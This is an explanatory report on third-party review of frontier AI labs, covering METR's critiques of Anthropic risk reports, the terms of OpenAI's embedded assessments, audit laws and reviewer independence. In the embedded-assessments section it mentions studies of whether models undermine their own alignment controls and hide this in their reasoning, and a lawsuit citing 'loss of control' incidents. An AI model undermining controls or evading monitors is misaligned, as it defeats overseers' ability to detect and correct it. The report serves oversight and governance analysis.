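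The most recent published review of an Anthropic risk report seems to be METR's from 8 May 2026. It covers one section of the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

METR's main complaint was about the same staff survey, discussed earlier under disagreements. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR (2026) writes that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report, and not also on its own tests and the model's record in public use.

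The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument. Anyone who heard only that METR "agreed" would miss this difference. It could matter for the next model, which may not have months of public use to make up for a weak argument.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took into account the changes Anthropic planned to make to the section. METR still didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It also noted that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had assessed a month earlier.

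METR has also tried reviewing companies at regular intervals, whether or not they are about to release anything. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI. This approach makes it less likely that an important internal model goes unreviewed because the company hasn't released it. But METR wrote the public report only after the companies had approved which private information it could disclose.

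### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic describes outside review of its Risk Reports as an experiment. It requires review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. If the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) requests a review of any other report, that review may stay private.

The policy is stricter about who may do the work. Reviewers must have significant experience of testing AI for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and must know how such tests can give misleading results. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and anyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, romantic partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. The company must consult its board about the choice of reviewer and get approval from the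 trust, which gained this power in April 2026.

Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid, such as those who don't depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. This test is weak, since an organisation that got 90 per cent of its income from AI labs would pass it. The policy also doesn't explicitly forbid Anthropic from paying a reviewer, so the trust would have to decide whether a fee created a conflict.

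Once Anthropic has chosen a reviewer, it must send the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. It may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It then asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the evidence and the reasoning, explains any disagreement with the key claims, recommends ways to reduce the risk, and judges whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

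Thirty days may be too short. METR spent about that long on Opus 4.6, but ten weeks on the pilot report and more than two months on the February Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will also normally approve the report before the reviewer receives it. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later. That would be an improvement, because directors could read the criticism before forming a view.

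Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. These terms are better than METR's for Opus 4.6, which let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove confidential details but not block a review.

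The policy doesn't require Anthropic to respond to a critical review or to delay anything because of one. The review's effect would depend on whether employees, directors or the public took it seriously.

The yearly third-party check of procedure is separate. The policy has no conflict-of-interest rules for it and no commitment to publish the result.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to systems that outsiders don't normally see. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit such assessors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. OpenAI announced its first four on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

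| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access agreed with OpenAI, for a narrower study than METR had proposed |
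| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment evaluations are good enough | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their raw reasoning |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

These studies could answer questions that tests of a finished model can't. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to investigate whether training rewards models for undermining control, whether models undermine control when OpenAI's staff use them, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that some of the models Apollo will see are unreleased.

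Goodfire's role is the furthest from an independent review. According to ITPro, Goodfire will help to debug models, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. Because Goodfire will help to fix the models, it has some reason to conclude that the fixes worked.

Assessors won't have as much access as employees. Transluce acknowledges this in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the fullest published account of any of the agreements. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits of its work. These rights matter because readers might otherwise mistake a question the assessors couldn't investigate for one they had settled.

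Transluce must first take a dispute over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also approach the committee directly. The committee is more independent than the executives but is still part of OpenAI, and Transluce describes no way to appeal to anyone outside.

The rules on talking to employees are more restrictive. The American public radio network NPR (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to warn the assessors about a faulty monitor would risk the company finding out. METR had better terms at Anthropic in 2025, when it could contact employees privately. OpenAI does let assessors ask to speak to more people. They can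 also ask for a formal statement about something they learned informally, which gives them something to cite, though the statement comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI's protocols for conflicts of interest include disclosures and cool-off periods. In other industries, a cool-off period usually stops a reviewer from taking a job with a company soon after reviewing it. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate concerns, but a company could use the same power to keep out a difficult critic. Such misuse would be easier to notice if the company published how many people it rejected, with a general reason for each.

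Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI will see it before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although its team will have access to at least one. This restriction is serious because Apollo's case for embedded assessors is based on dangers that arise before release. The board committee will receive the full findings, so it may be the only one to learn that an internal model behaved badly, and the public will depend on it to act.

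The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-level access. In October, METR had proposed what such access would cover, including the company's training code and simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's study will be narrower than that proposal.

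None of the four could have produced results by the end of November. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

An earlier investigation gives some idea of how much time such work needs. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. The three had 18 days of work between them, and Apollo's six people will have more than 25 times as much if they work full time for four months. The extra time may prove more valuable than a slightly longer list of documents.

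### Audits in law and the White House accord

All of these reviews have depended on a company's consent. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe the role of outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. Illinois will go further with SB 315, which provides for audits from 2028.

The value of a compulsory audit depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor can relatively easily establish whether a company kept a specific promise in its own framework, such as testing a model within six months. Checking whether the company's risk assessment is right would take the kind of work METR did on Anthropic's reports, and few organisations can do it. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports, investigated OpenAI's incident and joined OpenAI's pilot. If METR's methods miss a problem, several of the most important outside reviews may miss it too.

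The main American agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. That may well be true, since a pilot with limited access could satisfy a general promise of independent assessment.

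Courts can obtain evidence that invited reviewers have no power to demand. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's Attorney General described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents. But a lawsuit usually comes after something has gone wrong and can take years, so it is a poor way to check a model before release.

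### Can reviewers be independent of the labs?

Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what assessors examine, or set different terms for each of them. The worry is that a lab may not invite back a reviewer who displeases it. Anthropic decided not to have Apollo test the final version of Claude Opus 4. The company may have had other reasons, so this doesn't prove that labs drop reviewers for being critical, but it shows that a lab can leave a critical tester out of the next round.

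Reviewers' financial dependence on the labs is the easier problem to solve. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, and OpenAI covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic when it reviewed the pilot report, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. But unpaid reviewers need donors or other customers, and may not be able to afford enough staff to audit every major release.

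Outside review of AI labs could also follow the example of financial auditing. Companies pay their own auditors, but American law bars an audit firm from selling many other services to a listed company it audits, and requires the firm to change the partner in charge every five years. A similar ban for AI would stop a firm from both debugging a model and certifying it.

Access is harder to protect. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027 on better terms, and a harsh report could put that at risk even though nobody is paying for the report. The right to publish refusals helps, because shutting a critic out would hurt OpenAI's reputation. Agreeing on the second assessment before the first one starts would be a stronger protection, because the first one's findings couldn't then affect whether the assessors return. Regulators could also choose the reviewers and guarantee their access.

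METR's record suggests that depending on labs for access has not stopped it from criticizing them. It publicly called part of a Risk Report inadequate, and it disclosed that Anthropic had held a veto over its earlier review. Still, METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time. This could be because the risk was low, or because reviewers are reluctant to reject a conclusion outright. More reviews like these won't show which explanation is right unless a reviewer tells a lab that its conclusion is wrong, or events show that reviewers should have rejected a conclusion they accepted.
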